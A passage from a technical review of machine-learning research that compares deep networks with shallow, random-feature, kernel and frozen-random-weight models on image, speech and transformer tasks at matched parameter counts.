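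Much of the benefit of convolution is that it makes up for a lack of training examples. *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015) raised the accuracy of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to 78% by adding deformed copies of the training images. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) first trained a network without convolution on about 12 million other photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, the network reached 94.2%, compared with 75.4% for the paper's best network trained without the extra photographs. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with residual connections, scored 93.2% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. More data can therefore make up for most of what a fully connected network lacks on this task, though the two architectures may not be equally good, since ResNet-18 might also have scored higher with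 the extra photographs.

### What a failed imitation can prove

Urban and colleagues point out that success is more informative than failure in this kind of test. One accurate shallow student proves that an accurate shallow network exists. If every student does badly, the reason may be that no accurate shallow network exists, or that the researchers did not train the students well enough. Tuning makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

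The best fully connected student in Urban and colleagues' experiment reached 74.3% accuracy. Neyshabur later trained a fully connected network to 85.19% without a teacher, using a method that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Most of the remaining connections were local, so the trained network's structure resembled that of a convolutional layer. Neyshabur did not keep to Urban and colleagues' parameter budgets, but the result shows that the training method can account for much of a poor score.

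d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, give a clear example of a good solution that ordinary training misses. Any convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and many others are equal. They trained a small convolutional network to about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and rewrote it exactly as a fully connected network. Weights that give the fully connected architecture 72% accuracy therefore exist, but training the same architecture from an ordinary random start reached only about 55%. Even starting from the rewritten form of an untrained convolutional network raised the final accuracy by about five points. The rewritten network has far more parameters than the original, so this example doesn't settle whether an equally good fully connected network exists at the same size.

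A student network can fail to imitate its teacher even when a perfect solution is certain to exist. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student with exactly the same architecture as its teacher, a 20-layer residual network, so copying the teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement. But the student chose the same class as the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when they moved the student's starting weights 37.5% of the way towards the teacher's, but 25% was not enough.

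Close imitation is not always desirable either. In some of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a student had higher test accuracy than a teacher with the same architecture, which is possible only if the student doesn't copy the teacher exactly. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student can move closer to its teacher without getting better at the task. The student's test error is therefore more informative than its agreement with the teacher for questions about depth.

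Deep networks can also benefit from having a teacher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that a language model with 300 million parameters reached a lower loss when it learned from another model of the same size and architecture. It also distilled an ensemble with 2.4 billion parameters into a 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. The training targets alone can make a considerable difference when architecture and parameter count are fixed.

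This advantage may disappear when data are plentiful. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They conclude that distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or computation, although it can reach the same loss with fewer resources. They also find that a better teacher sometimes produces a worse student, because the teacher's outputs become too hard to imitate. If the same holds for small speech networks, a shallow network trained on enough labelled speech might match the student on TIMIT without a teacher. The study did not test this, because it did not vary depth separately.

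### Wider layers with the same number of weights

Researchers can also vary a network's width at a fixed parameter count. Widening a layer normally adds parameters, so it is hard to tell whether any improvement comes from the extra units or the extra weights. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, separated the two by widening each layer and permanently setting randomly chosen weights to zero, so that the number of remaining weights equalled that of the original network. They then trained the remaining weights as usual.

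Their largest test used ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Width here is the number of channels (separate filters) in the first layer, and the other layers widen in proportion.

| Width | 64 | 90 | 128 | 181 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights with all connections (millions) | 11.7 | 22.8 | 45.7 | 90.7 | 180.6 |
| Accuracy with all connections | 68.03% | 69.11% | 70.22% | 70.91% | 71.89% |
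| Accuracy with 11.7 million weights | 68.03% | 69.56% | 70.02% | 70.66% | 70.53% |

Increasing the width from 64 to 181 raised accuracy by 2.9 points when the number of weights grew too, and by 2.6 points when sparser connections kept it at 11.7 million. About 90% of the improvement therefore required no additional weights. But the sparse network did slightly worse at width 256 than at 181, and having so few connections per unit also made the training data harder to fit.

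The gain was larger in a very small network. A fully connected MNIST network with 3,970 weights has five hidden units, and its accuracy was about 90%. Spreading the same number of weights over 80 or 160 units raised this to 96.3%. When Golubeva and colleagues removed the activation functions, widening the network still raised accuracy, to 92.7%. They argue that the improvement cannot come only from the greater capacity of a wider ReLU network. However, a linear network with five hidden units has to compute all ten outputs from five numbers, and widening removes this restriction. Greater capacity may therefore explain part of the gain in both cases.

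As a possible explanation, they propose that the best sparse network is the one whose initial random features are most like those of an infinitely wide network. Too few units make the features noisy, while too few connections per unit distort them. For a network with d inputs and as many weights as a fully connected network of width c, they estimate that the best proportion of connections is √(c/(4d)). With d = 784 and c = 8, this is about 5%, or roughly 160 units. In their MNIST experiment with these values, test accuracy peaked at a similar width.

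Whether extra width helps depends on how it is obtained. Golubeva and colleagues also tried widening alternate layers and narrowing the others, which brought almost no improvement. When they instead replaced each table of weights with a product of two smaller tables, accuracy improved with width up to a point but usually stayed below that of the original network. Random sparsity worked better, but it takes extra memory that the number of weights doesn't reflect, because the program has to store the position of every connection. Current hardware also saves little or no time by skipping the weights that are zero.

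More recent experiments also show that small networks can lose many connections without losing much accuracy. In *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025), cutting the first layer of an MNIST network from about 100,000 weights to about 1,000, with the number of units held at 128, lowered accuracy by only about 3%. *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks* (2026) compared networks whose units all have about the same number of random connections with networks where some units have many more than others. Accuracy did not differ significantly across four data sets, with between 80% and 99.9% of connections removed. These tasks are easy for fully connected networks, and the paper warns that the pattern of connections may matter more when capacity is scarce.

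### Layers in sequence and side by side

Residual networks allow a particularly direct comparison between deep and shallow designs. With a residual connection, layer h computes

z_h = z_(h−1) + F_h(z_(h−1)).

If the functions F were linear, a stack of four residual layers would expand into a sum of 16 terms, one for each choice of which layers to apply and which to skip. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes earlier work that similarly interprets a residual network as a collection of many shallower networks.

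Bermeitinger, Hrycej and Handschuh (2023), in *Make Deep Networks Shallow Again*, keep only the terms that involve at most one layer. The result is

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x) + F₃(x) + F₄(x),

in which all four layers receive the same input and work side by side. This parallel network has exactly as many parameters as the sequential one but only one layer of depth, apart from the linear layers at the input and output. The approximation is not exact for nonlinear layers, so they trained both versions from the same starting weights to see whether they would perform equally well.

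The experiments consisted of 6,912 runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with between one and 32 convolutional layers. The table shows the average validation loss in nats, with networks grouped by the number of training targets per parameter. Each image counts as ten targets. The top row has the fewest targets per parameter and therefore the largest networks.

| Targets per parameter | MNIST, sequential | MNIST, parallel | CIFAR-10, sequential | CIFAR-10, parallel |
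|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 2.031 | 1.324 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.124 | 0.115 | 1.317 | 1.249 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 1.347 | 1.342 |
| Above 10 | 0.136 | 0.149 | 1.654 | 1.689 |

The parallel networks had the lower validation loss in five of the eight comparisons, while the sequential ones had the lower training loss in seven. Depth therefore helped the networks fit the training data but did not consistently improve their performance on validation images. Bermeitinger and colleagues conclude that the two designs are roughly equivalent at equal parameter counts.

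This is weak evidence about good image classifiers, because the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were poor. The lowest average loss, 1.249 nats, corresponds to a typical probability of 29% for the correct class. The largest sequential networks overfitted so badly that their loss was close to the 2.30 nats of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. Every run lasted 100 passes with a fixed learning rate, and the study reports losses without accuracies. It used the standard test set for validation, which left no separate set for a final check. One group of experiments, which traded layers for filters, also did not match parameter counts. Urban and colleagues trained much more accurate networks, so their finding of a clear benefit from several convolutional layers is the better guide for this task.

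### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Direct replications of the TIMIT and CIFAR-10 experiments with current training methods are scarce, and the closest recent studies cover narrower tasks. *MEDAL* (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, to reproduce another method's compressed version of the data. It varied the depth and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count fixed. Relatively shallow networks reproduced the compressed version almost perfectly, and more layers brought little systematic benefit. This agrees with Ba and Caruana's result, but accurately imitating a given set of points is easier than achieving low test error on speech or photographs.

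A different pattern appears when a network learns several tasks in succession. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) compares fully connected networks with two, three and four hidden layers, each with about 1.93 million parameters, on five successive tasks made from MNIST. Average accuracy on new tasks rose with depth, from 79.2% to 84.2% to 87.4%, but so did the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, from 26.8 to 42.1 to 59.3 percentage points. Which network did best therefore depended on when accuracy was measured.

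The Fashion-MNIST comparison by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues is closer to the original question, although its networks differ nearly sixfold in parameter count. Without a penalty on large weights, halving the learning rate raised test accuracy by 1.2 points for the network with three hidden layers and lowered it by 0.5 points for the network with one. Both changes are larger than the gap between the best versions of the two networks, so anyone repeating the comparison at matched parameter counts would need to tune each network separately.

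## Random-feature and kernel models against trained networks on real data

All the weights of the shallow networks in the TIMIT and CIFAR-10 experiments were trained. In theory, random-feature models need very many units because their inner weights cannot adapt to the target. Several research groups have built random-feature models with hundreds of thousands or millions of features and compared them with deep networks on speech and images. Others have used kernel machines, which correspond to infinitely many features.

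### How random features approximate a kernel

A kernel K(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), where s sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the n training examples,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n,

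and training finds the coefficients αᵢ. Standard methods compare every pair of training examples. For a speech data set with 7.7 million examples, that means about 59 trillion comparisons.

May, Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, avoid this with a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. It applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − z. Any such kernel, suitably scaled, is an average over random waves:

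K(x, z) = E[2 cos(ω · x + b) cos(ω · z + b)].

The shift b is uniform between 0 and 2π, and the distribution of ω depends on the kernel. It is normal for the Gaussian kernel and Cauchy for the Laplacian kernel, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. A Cauchy distribution often produces very large values. Drawing D waves at random and averaging over them approximates the kernel, so a linear model on the features √(2/D) cos(ω · x + b) behaves approximately like the kernel machine. This linear model is a random-feature model with the cosine as its activation function.

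With d inputs, approximating the kernel to within an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² random features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 360 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 36,000 features. Adding features brings the model closer to the kernel machine, which may itself fit the target poorly.

### Speech recognition

May and colleagues compared random-feature models with deep networks on telephone conversations in Bengali and Cantonese, English broadcast news, and the TIMIT speech dataset. Each model assigns each short snippet of sound to one of 147 to 5,000 classes, and a separate language model helps turn the class probabilities into text. The random-feature models had 100,000 features, or 200,000 for TIMIT. The deep networks had four hidden layers of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 units.

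The table gives the test error, measured in characters for Cantonese, phonemes for TIMIT and words for the other two. It lists two parameter counts where two versions tied on the data used to select the best model. The counts follow from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

| Data | Random features: trainable | Random features: total | Random features: error | Deep network: parameters | Deep network: error |
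|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 25 million | 61 million | 69.2% | 51 million | 69.1% |
| Broadcast news | 105 million | 106 or 141 million | 11.9% | 20 million | 11.7% |
| Cantonese | 25 million | 61 million | 63.2% | 13 or 51 million | 63.7% |
| TIMIT | 20 million | 21 million | 20.4% | 50 million | 20.5% |

The models' error rates differ by at most half a percentage point, although their trainable parameter counts differ by factors of about two to five. On broadcast news, the random-feature model had five times as many trainable parameters as the deep network and did slightly worse, while on TIMIT it had fewer than half as many and did slightly better.

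However, these random-feature models had additions that improved their results. One was a layer of 100 to 1,000 linear units between the features and the outputs, which May and colleagues trained along with the output weights. On Bengali, this bottleneck cut the number of trainable parameters from 100 million to 25 million. It can only reduce what the model can represent, yet with the Laplacian kernel it lowered the error on development data from 74.5% to 72.1%. It also makes the loss non-convex, and a convex loss is one of the main attractions of random features.

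Another addition was feature selection. In each of 50 rounds, the program drew new random features, briefly trained the output weights and kept the features with the largest weights. It chose 100,000 features from about 2.5 million candidates. On Cantonese, this lowered the error of the plain Laplacian model from 69.9% to 68.4% without changing its size. The Cauchy distribution makes each Laplacian feature depend mostly on a few inputs, so selection can find useful combinations of inputs. Gaussian features mix all the inputs more evenly, and selecting among them helped much less.

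May and colleagues also changed the rule for when to reduce the learning rate and stop training, for both kinds of model. Without any of these additions, the best random-feature model trailed the best deep network by 1.5 points on Bengali, 0.9 on Cantonese and 1.2 on TIMIT. On broadcast news, the plain version would have needed 500 million output weights, too many to fit in memory.

Even without feature selection, a model with the bottleneck and the new stopping rule, whose features each used five randomly chosen inputs, came within 0.7 points of the best deep network on all four sets of development data. Random inner weights can therefore work almost as well as trained ones on these tasks. However, the deep networks were fully connected, and May and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional or recurrent networks and newer training methods could have improved on them.

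An earlier comparison shows that the choice of performance measure also matters. In *A Comparison between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2016) found that a random-feature model classified 51.2% of broadcast news snippets correctly, between the 50.8% and 52.7% of two deep networks. But its word error rate was 18.6%, higher than the networks' 16.7% and 16.6%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the networks gave more concentrated probabilities, which worked better with the language model. When they considered this concentration in deciding when to stop training, the word error rate fell to 17.5% for the random-feature model and 16.1% for the better network.

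### Photographs without convolution

*How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (2014) describes an even larger random-feature model, with 4 million features, trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The model's best test error was 42.2%, compared with 43.3% for a fully connected network with hidden layers of 4,000, 2,000 and 2,000 units. The two are fairly close in trainable parameters, with 40 million output weights in the random-feature model and about 24 million parameters in the network. But each random feature also needs 3,072 fixed weights, or 12.3 billion across all features, so the random-feature model's total count is about 500 times the network's.

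On MNIST, the deep network had an error of 0.69% and the random-feature model 0.85%, a difference of 16 images in 10,000. The random-feature model had 150,000 features and 1.5 million trainable parameters, while the network had about 10.8 million. If fixed weights are also counted, the random-feature model is the larger of the two, with about 119 million parameters.

Total parameter count affects training time less than these figures suggest. On the Bengali speech data, a random-feature model with 25 million trainable parameters took about five hours to train on one graphics processor. A deep network with 15 million took about five hours plus 12 hours of preliminary training. The random-feature model also had fewer settings to tune. The timed models were not the most accurate ones.

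The two kinds of model seem to make partly different mistakes. Adding their scores reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 40.3%, lower than either model achieved alone. Similar error rates therefore don't mean the models learned the same function.

### Convolutional kernels

A kernel can also include the structure of a convolutional network. As the network's layers widen, the average over its random starting weights approaches a fixed kernel, which a program can calculate without building the network. Training only the output weights gives the infinite-width limit of a random-feature model. The kernel for the infinite-width limit of a linearised network is called the tangent kernel.

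Such a kernel has no meaningful parameter count. The corresponding network has infinitely many weights, whereas the fitted predictor has one coefficient per training example and class. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten classes, that is 500,000 coefficients. Doubling the number of images would double the number of coefficients without changing the architecture. The predictor also has to store the training images because it compares each new image with them.

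*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) calculated tangent kernels for convolutional networks and tested them on CIFAR-10. The best kernel, with 11 layers, reached about 77% accuracy. The corresponding finite networks, trained without batch normalisation or extra copies of the images, scored about six points higher. Training the features therefore helped, but the kernel was still far ahead of the 58% that random features without convolution had reached. The studies prepared their data differently, so this comparison is rough, but a gap of almost 20 points suggests that much of the value of convolution remains when the features are fixed.

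*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with their kernels more broadly. Convolutional networks of finite width did better than their kernels, but fully connected networks did worse than theirs. The kernel for training only the output layer often beat the tangent kernel, which corresponds to small changes in all the weights. Large learning rates and penalties on large weights made finite networks behave less like their kernels. Even for the same architecture, the result of comparing a network with its kernel therefore depends on how the network is trained.

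### The gap between a network and its own tangent kernel

A single score at one data set size can hide a difference that appears only with more examples. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks and their tangent kernels on increasing numbers of examples m and measured

gap(m) = test error of the tangent kernel − test error of the network.

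A positive gap between a trained network and its tangent kernel means that the features learned in training are more useful than those available at the start. Parameter count cannot explain the gap, because a tangent kernel computed from a finite network is equivalent to the linearised network, which has the same number of trainable parameters as the original. For example, both have 494,001 parameters when the network has 30 inputs and four hidden layers of 400 units.

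One target was a staircase function of 30 binary inputs, a sum of eight products of one to seven inputs each. Another was a degree-five polynomial in three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional input. On both, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's at about 1,000 examples. This agrees with the theory that trained networks need far less data when a target depends on a few inputs or directions.

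On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet (a residual convolutional network with many channels per layer) performed about as well as its tangent kernel with up to roughly 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional kernel, which already favours the local patterns that matter in photographs. The kernel of a fully connected network has no such advantage on the staircase function.

On the synthetic targets, adding units, and therefore parameters, beyond a certain width changed neither the networks' test error nor the number of examples at which they began to outperform the models they were compared with. Greater depth generally reduced the error for a given number of examples. This modestly supports the view that depth matters more than parameter count, but these targets suit trained networks particularly well.

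Göring and colleagues then tested whether how much the features change predicts the gap. One measure compares the tangent kernel before and after training. It is 0 if the two kernels differ only in scale, and rises towards 1 as they become less alike. They trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones, from which a network can't learn anything useful for new examples. If a large change meant better features, the measure should have separated the two cases.

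For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it did not. On the staircase function, the change was larger for correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. This difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, but the test error hardly changed, so the weights can evidently move by very different amounts and still give similar accuracy.

A second measure, the number of directions in the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the network's output, also failed to distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on shuffled ones. When Göring and colleagues instead measured how well these directions matched the true target, the result closely followed the test error. This measure is useful in simulations but can't be computed on real data, where the true target is unknown.

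The experiments with shuffled labels show that a network's features can change a lot without giving low test error. A large change is not always necessary either, because a network may start with features that already suit the task. Measuring how much the features change is therefore a poor substitute for comparing test errors directly.

### Perfect training accuracy with a random first layer

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, report a more severe failure of fixed features. They trained shallow networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units on 4,000 MNIST images. When they kept the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output weights, the networks reached zero training error but had very large test errors. The same happened in a simulated regression task with five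 inputs. They conclude that good predictions depend on learning the right features.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the large test error may come from how Kim and colleagues fitted the output weights. A model with 4,000 random features and 4,000 examples is at the interpolation threshold, where test error can peak if there is no ridge penalty. With more features than examples, many combinations of output weights have no effect on the training predictions, so gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. Kim and colleagues drew these values at random instead of setting them to zero, which adds noise to the predictions for new images. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, a random-feature model achieved about 1% error on MNIST, although it was trained on millions of altered copies of the images.

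A fully trained network can have the same problem, because allowing the inner weights to change evidently doesn't ensure that they learn useful features. Kim and colleagues trained all 3,975,010 parameters of a network with 5,000 hidden units on the 4,000 images, using two learning rates, and the training loss reached zero in every run. After 4,000 passes through the data, the test loss was 0.523 with a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.048 with a learning rate of 0.01. Images of the learned features also looked much clearer at the larger learning rate. Longer training at the smaller rate barely helped, with the test loss still at 0.515 after ten times as many passes and 0.497 after 25 times as many.

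Kim and colleagues mainly study networks with few inputs and hidden units relative to the number of training examples. They prove that, under strong assumptions about the target and the training process, such networks recover the correct features as the amount of data grows. These networks can still have more parameters than training examples, because two hidden layers of 1,000 units each are connected by about a million weights.

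In one simulation, the data had 20 inputs and came from a network with two hidden layers of five units. With 500 examples, a trained network of the same shape, with 141 parameters, had a test error of 0.05, while one with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 1,023,001 parameters had an error of 0.21. The small network recovered the most important direction in the first layer with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.16 for the large one. With 50,000 examples, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.88 respectively, and both networks had an error of 0.01. The small network had the advantage of matching the true architecture, which nobody knows for real data. But the large network caught up with the same number of parameters once it had enough examples to find the right features.

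### When fixed features do better

Learned features can also be worse than fixed ones. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, found that feature learning often raised the test error of fully connected networks on image data sets. These networks did better in the lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that the model behaves like a kernel machine. Feature learning did help modern convolutional networks.

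Their explanation is that training concentrates a fully connected network on a small number of features. This helps when the target depends on only a few directions, as in the staircase example. But an image's correct label should stay the same when an object shifts or bends slightly. A function built from a few sharp features tends to change too much under such deformations, whereas a kernel spreads its prediction over many features and is smoother. Petrini and colleagues found that fixed features also had the advantage when the targets were smooth random functions on a sphere, where they could calculate how the error falls with the number of examples.

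This result implies that the benefit of training the inner weights depends on the architecture and the data. It may also explain why random features did as well as a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, although the difference there was small and the networks were trained differently.

Deep networks are not the only models that learn features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) introduced the recursive feature machine in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. It is a kernel machine that learns which directions in the input matter. The kernel measures distance as

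√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)),

where the matrix M starts as the identity, so that all directions count equally. After fitting the kernel machine f, the program calculates how steeply its prediction changes in each direction at the training examples and sets

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

It then fits the kernel machine again with the new distance, and repeats the two steps several times. If the prediction depends mainly on one input, differences in that input soon dominate the distance. With 100 inputs, M has 5,050 distinct entries, in addition to the coefficients for the training examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the first layers of trained networks emphasise similar directions, and that the method performed very well on tabular data, such as medical records.

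*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to larger tables. It splits the data with a decision tree and fits a separate recursive feature machine to each part, so the directions that matter can differ between parts. It had the best overall performance on 100 regression data sets and was competitive with the best on 200 classification data sets, in a comparison with 31 other methods. These included boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for such data, and a large pretrained network. On tabular data, then, a model can benefit from feature learning without a stack of trained layers.

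## Deep networks with inner weights frozen at random

The random-feature models that rivalled trained networks on speech and photographs had one layer of random units and a trained output layer. A deep network can also keep its inner weights random, but it has more places for trainable parameters. They can be placed at the input or between the layers, or they can select which random weights to use. In these experiments, the position of the trainable parameters often affects performance more than their number.

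### Rescaling random convolutional features

The earliest results came from image recognition. According to Zhong and Andreas, Jarrett and co-authors discovered in 2009 that a linear combination of features from a one-layer convolutional network with random weights did about as well on visual tasks as fully trained networks. In 2011, Saxe and co-authors found that changing the architecture improved performance more than training the weights did.

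Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze every weight in much deeper networks, including those of the output layer, and trained only the parameters of batch normalisation. This standard step rescales each feature to a common mean and spread over a batch of examples, then replaces the rescaled feature z with γz + β, where γ and β are two trainable numbers for that feature. The table shows the results for residual networks on CIFAR-10.

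| Layers | Relative width | Total parameters | Trained parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 175,000 | 1,120 | 48% |
| 110 | 1 | 1.73 million | 8,300 | 69.5% |
| 434 | 1 | 6.98 million | 32,500 | 80% |
| 14 | 32 | 177 million | 35,800 | 73% |
| 866 | 1 | 14.0 million | 64,700 | 82% |

Freezing the random weights lowered the 110-layer network's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 93.3% with all parameters trained to 69.5%. That is still high for a network with only 0.48% of its parameters trained, and He and colleagues likewise found large gains from training a few units in each layer.

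Depth helped more than width here. The 434-layer network scored 7 points higher than the wide 14-layer network, with a similar number of trained parameters and only a twenty-fifth as many parameters in total. Schröder and colleagues calculated that wide random networks usually did better than deep ones, but those networks had trainable weights only at the output. With batch normalisation, each extra layer also adds trainable parameters that act on that layer's features.

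To test whether other parameters would work as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of γ and β. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 56%, compared with 82% for the same number of batch-normalisation parameters. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network with at most 175,000 trained batch-normalisation parameters had the right class among its top five predictions 32% of the time. Training its output layer instead, as in an ordinary random-feature model, used about 2 million parameters and gave 2.7%.

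Training moved γ close to zero for between a quarter and a half of the features, which effectively removed them from the network.

### Choosing a subnetwork is a form of learning

A network can also learn by discarding individual weights while leaving the others at their random values. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give each weight w a score s and use only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%. The input to unit v is then

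I_v = Σᵤ w_uv Z_u h(s_uv),

where Z_u is the output of unit u in the previous layer, and h is 1 for a selected weight and 0 otherwise. Because h is flat almost everywhere, its slope gives gradient descent no information. The method therefore treats h(s) as if it were s when computing gradients, which gives the update

s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂J/∂I_v) Z_u w_uv,

where J is the loss and α the learning rate. Ordinary training would change the weight itself by −α (∂J/∂I_v) Z_u. The two steps differ only by the fixed factor w_uv.

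An earlier search method by Zhou and colleagues found subnetworks with 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the random network was wide and deep enough, the new method found a subnetwork as accurate as the full network with all its weights trained. On ImageNet, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 while using fewer weights.

That comparison understates how many parameters the random network has and how much the search learns. The network is a widened ResNet-50, and even the standard ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, compared with 21.8 million in ResNet-34. The search learned a score for every weight in the wider network, so it adjusted more numbers than training ResNet-34 did. The selection of weights also holds a lot of information about the task. There are about 2^881,000 ways to keep 30% of a million weights, so the selection can store up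 to 881,000 bits even though no weight has changed.

According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), Malach and co-authors proved in 2020 that a random ReLU network contains a subnetwork that approximates a target network, if the random network's size is polynomial in the target's. Orseau, Pensia and their co-authors then reduced the required excess to a logarithmic factor. The factor is logarithmic because each added weight doubles the number of subsets. Ten random weights have 1,024 subsets, each with its own sum. A group of weights whose size grows only as log(1/ε) is therefore very likely to contain a subset whose sum is within ε of a given target weight, so choosing which random weights to keep can replace learning that weight precisely.

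The search also doesn't save computation. *Double-Scoring* (2026) presents a more reliable version of the method by Ramanujan and colleagues, and this version takes essentially as much computation as standard training.

Subnetworks also work in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built every layer of a translation model from a single set of random weights by selecting a different subset for each layer. With input embeddings taken from a trained model, it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) on one data set and 92% of a larger trained transformer's score on another. With random embeddings, the figures fell to about 85% and 63%. Much of the performance therefore depended on the learned embeddings.

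### Transformers with only their embeddings trained

Zhong and Andreas kept all of the random weights in a transformer's inner layers and trained only the embedding and unembedding tables. They tested two-layer models on four tasks with exact answers. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it finds the value that follows a given marker earlier in the sequence. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of parentheses balances.

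At a width of 1,024, the frozen models solved all four tasks perfectly. The main results also include fully trained models with a width of only 16.

| Task | Frozen, width 1,024: trained parameters | Accuracy | Fully trained, width 16: trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 203,776 | 100% | 9,776 | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 626,688 | 100% | 16,384 | 12.0% |
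| Decimal addition | 104,448 | 100% | 8,224 | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 90,112 | 100% | 8,000 | 100% |

The counts follow from the architecture. Outside the embedding tables, a two-layer transformer of width d has 24d² + 28d parameters, or 25,194,496 at width 1,024 and 6,592 at width 16. The tables grow in proportion to the width. For modular addition, the reported table sizes imply a vocabulary of 97 tokens, although Zhong and Andreas describe addition modulo 199. With 199 tokens, the two counts would be about 413,000 and 13,000.

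The models are not matched in size, since the frozen ones have 11 to 38 times as many trainable parameters as the fully trained ones and about 1,600 to 3,200 times as many parameters in total. A fully trained transformer with the same trainable count as the frozen one would be roughly 60 to 150 units wide, depending on the task. The results therefore show that random inner layers can carry out these computations, but not that they make better use of each trainable parameter. At equal width, the frozen models had no consistent advantage. Fully trained models of width 1,024 also scored 100% on three tasks and 92.3% on parentheses, a lower score that Zhong and Andreas suspect was due to poor training settings. Frozen models of width 16 scored 1.3%, 7.5%, 26.6% and 87.3% on the four tasks.

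These results depended on training the input embeddings. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding table, which makes the model an ordinary random-feature model, it found the needle 17.7% of the time and scored 27.3% on decimal addition. Training only the input embeddings gave 100% on both tasks. The embeddings pass through every random layer, so training them changes all the features those layers compute, while a trained output layer can only combine existing features.

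Trained embeddings seem to work by confining the computation to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. For modular addition, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variation in the frozen model's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained model. When frozen transformers had to imitate other random transformers, their error rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 32, which suggests that they can only perform computations that need few dimensions.

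Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that a random transformer can imitate any smaller one exactly if it is wide enough. Their theorem covers transformers made only of attention layers. If the target has L layers with H heads each, H is at least 2, each head has d dimensions and the input has d₀, then with probability 1 a width of

2H(H^L − 1)d/(H − 1) + H^L d₀

is enough. The random model needs a separate block of its embedding for each sequence of heads through which information can pass, and there are H^L such sequences. With two heads, three layers, d = 28 and d₀ = 30, the formula gives 1,024, whereas an ordinary transformer with those heads would be 56 units wide. With 12 heads and 12 layers, it gives trillions. Any construction that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is still about 3 million in that case.

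Gradient descent may also fail to find the right embeddings. Liu and colleagues tested a task that requires following a chain of three references through a sequence. An attention-only random model with the width given by the theorem scored 32.6%, while a fully trained model scored 99.5%. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised the random model's score to 92.6%, although the theorem does not cover layer normalisation.

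### What one trainable parameter can store

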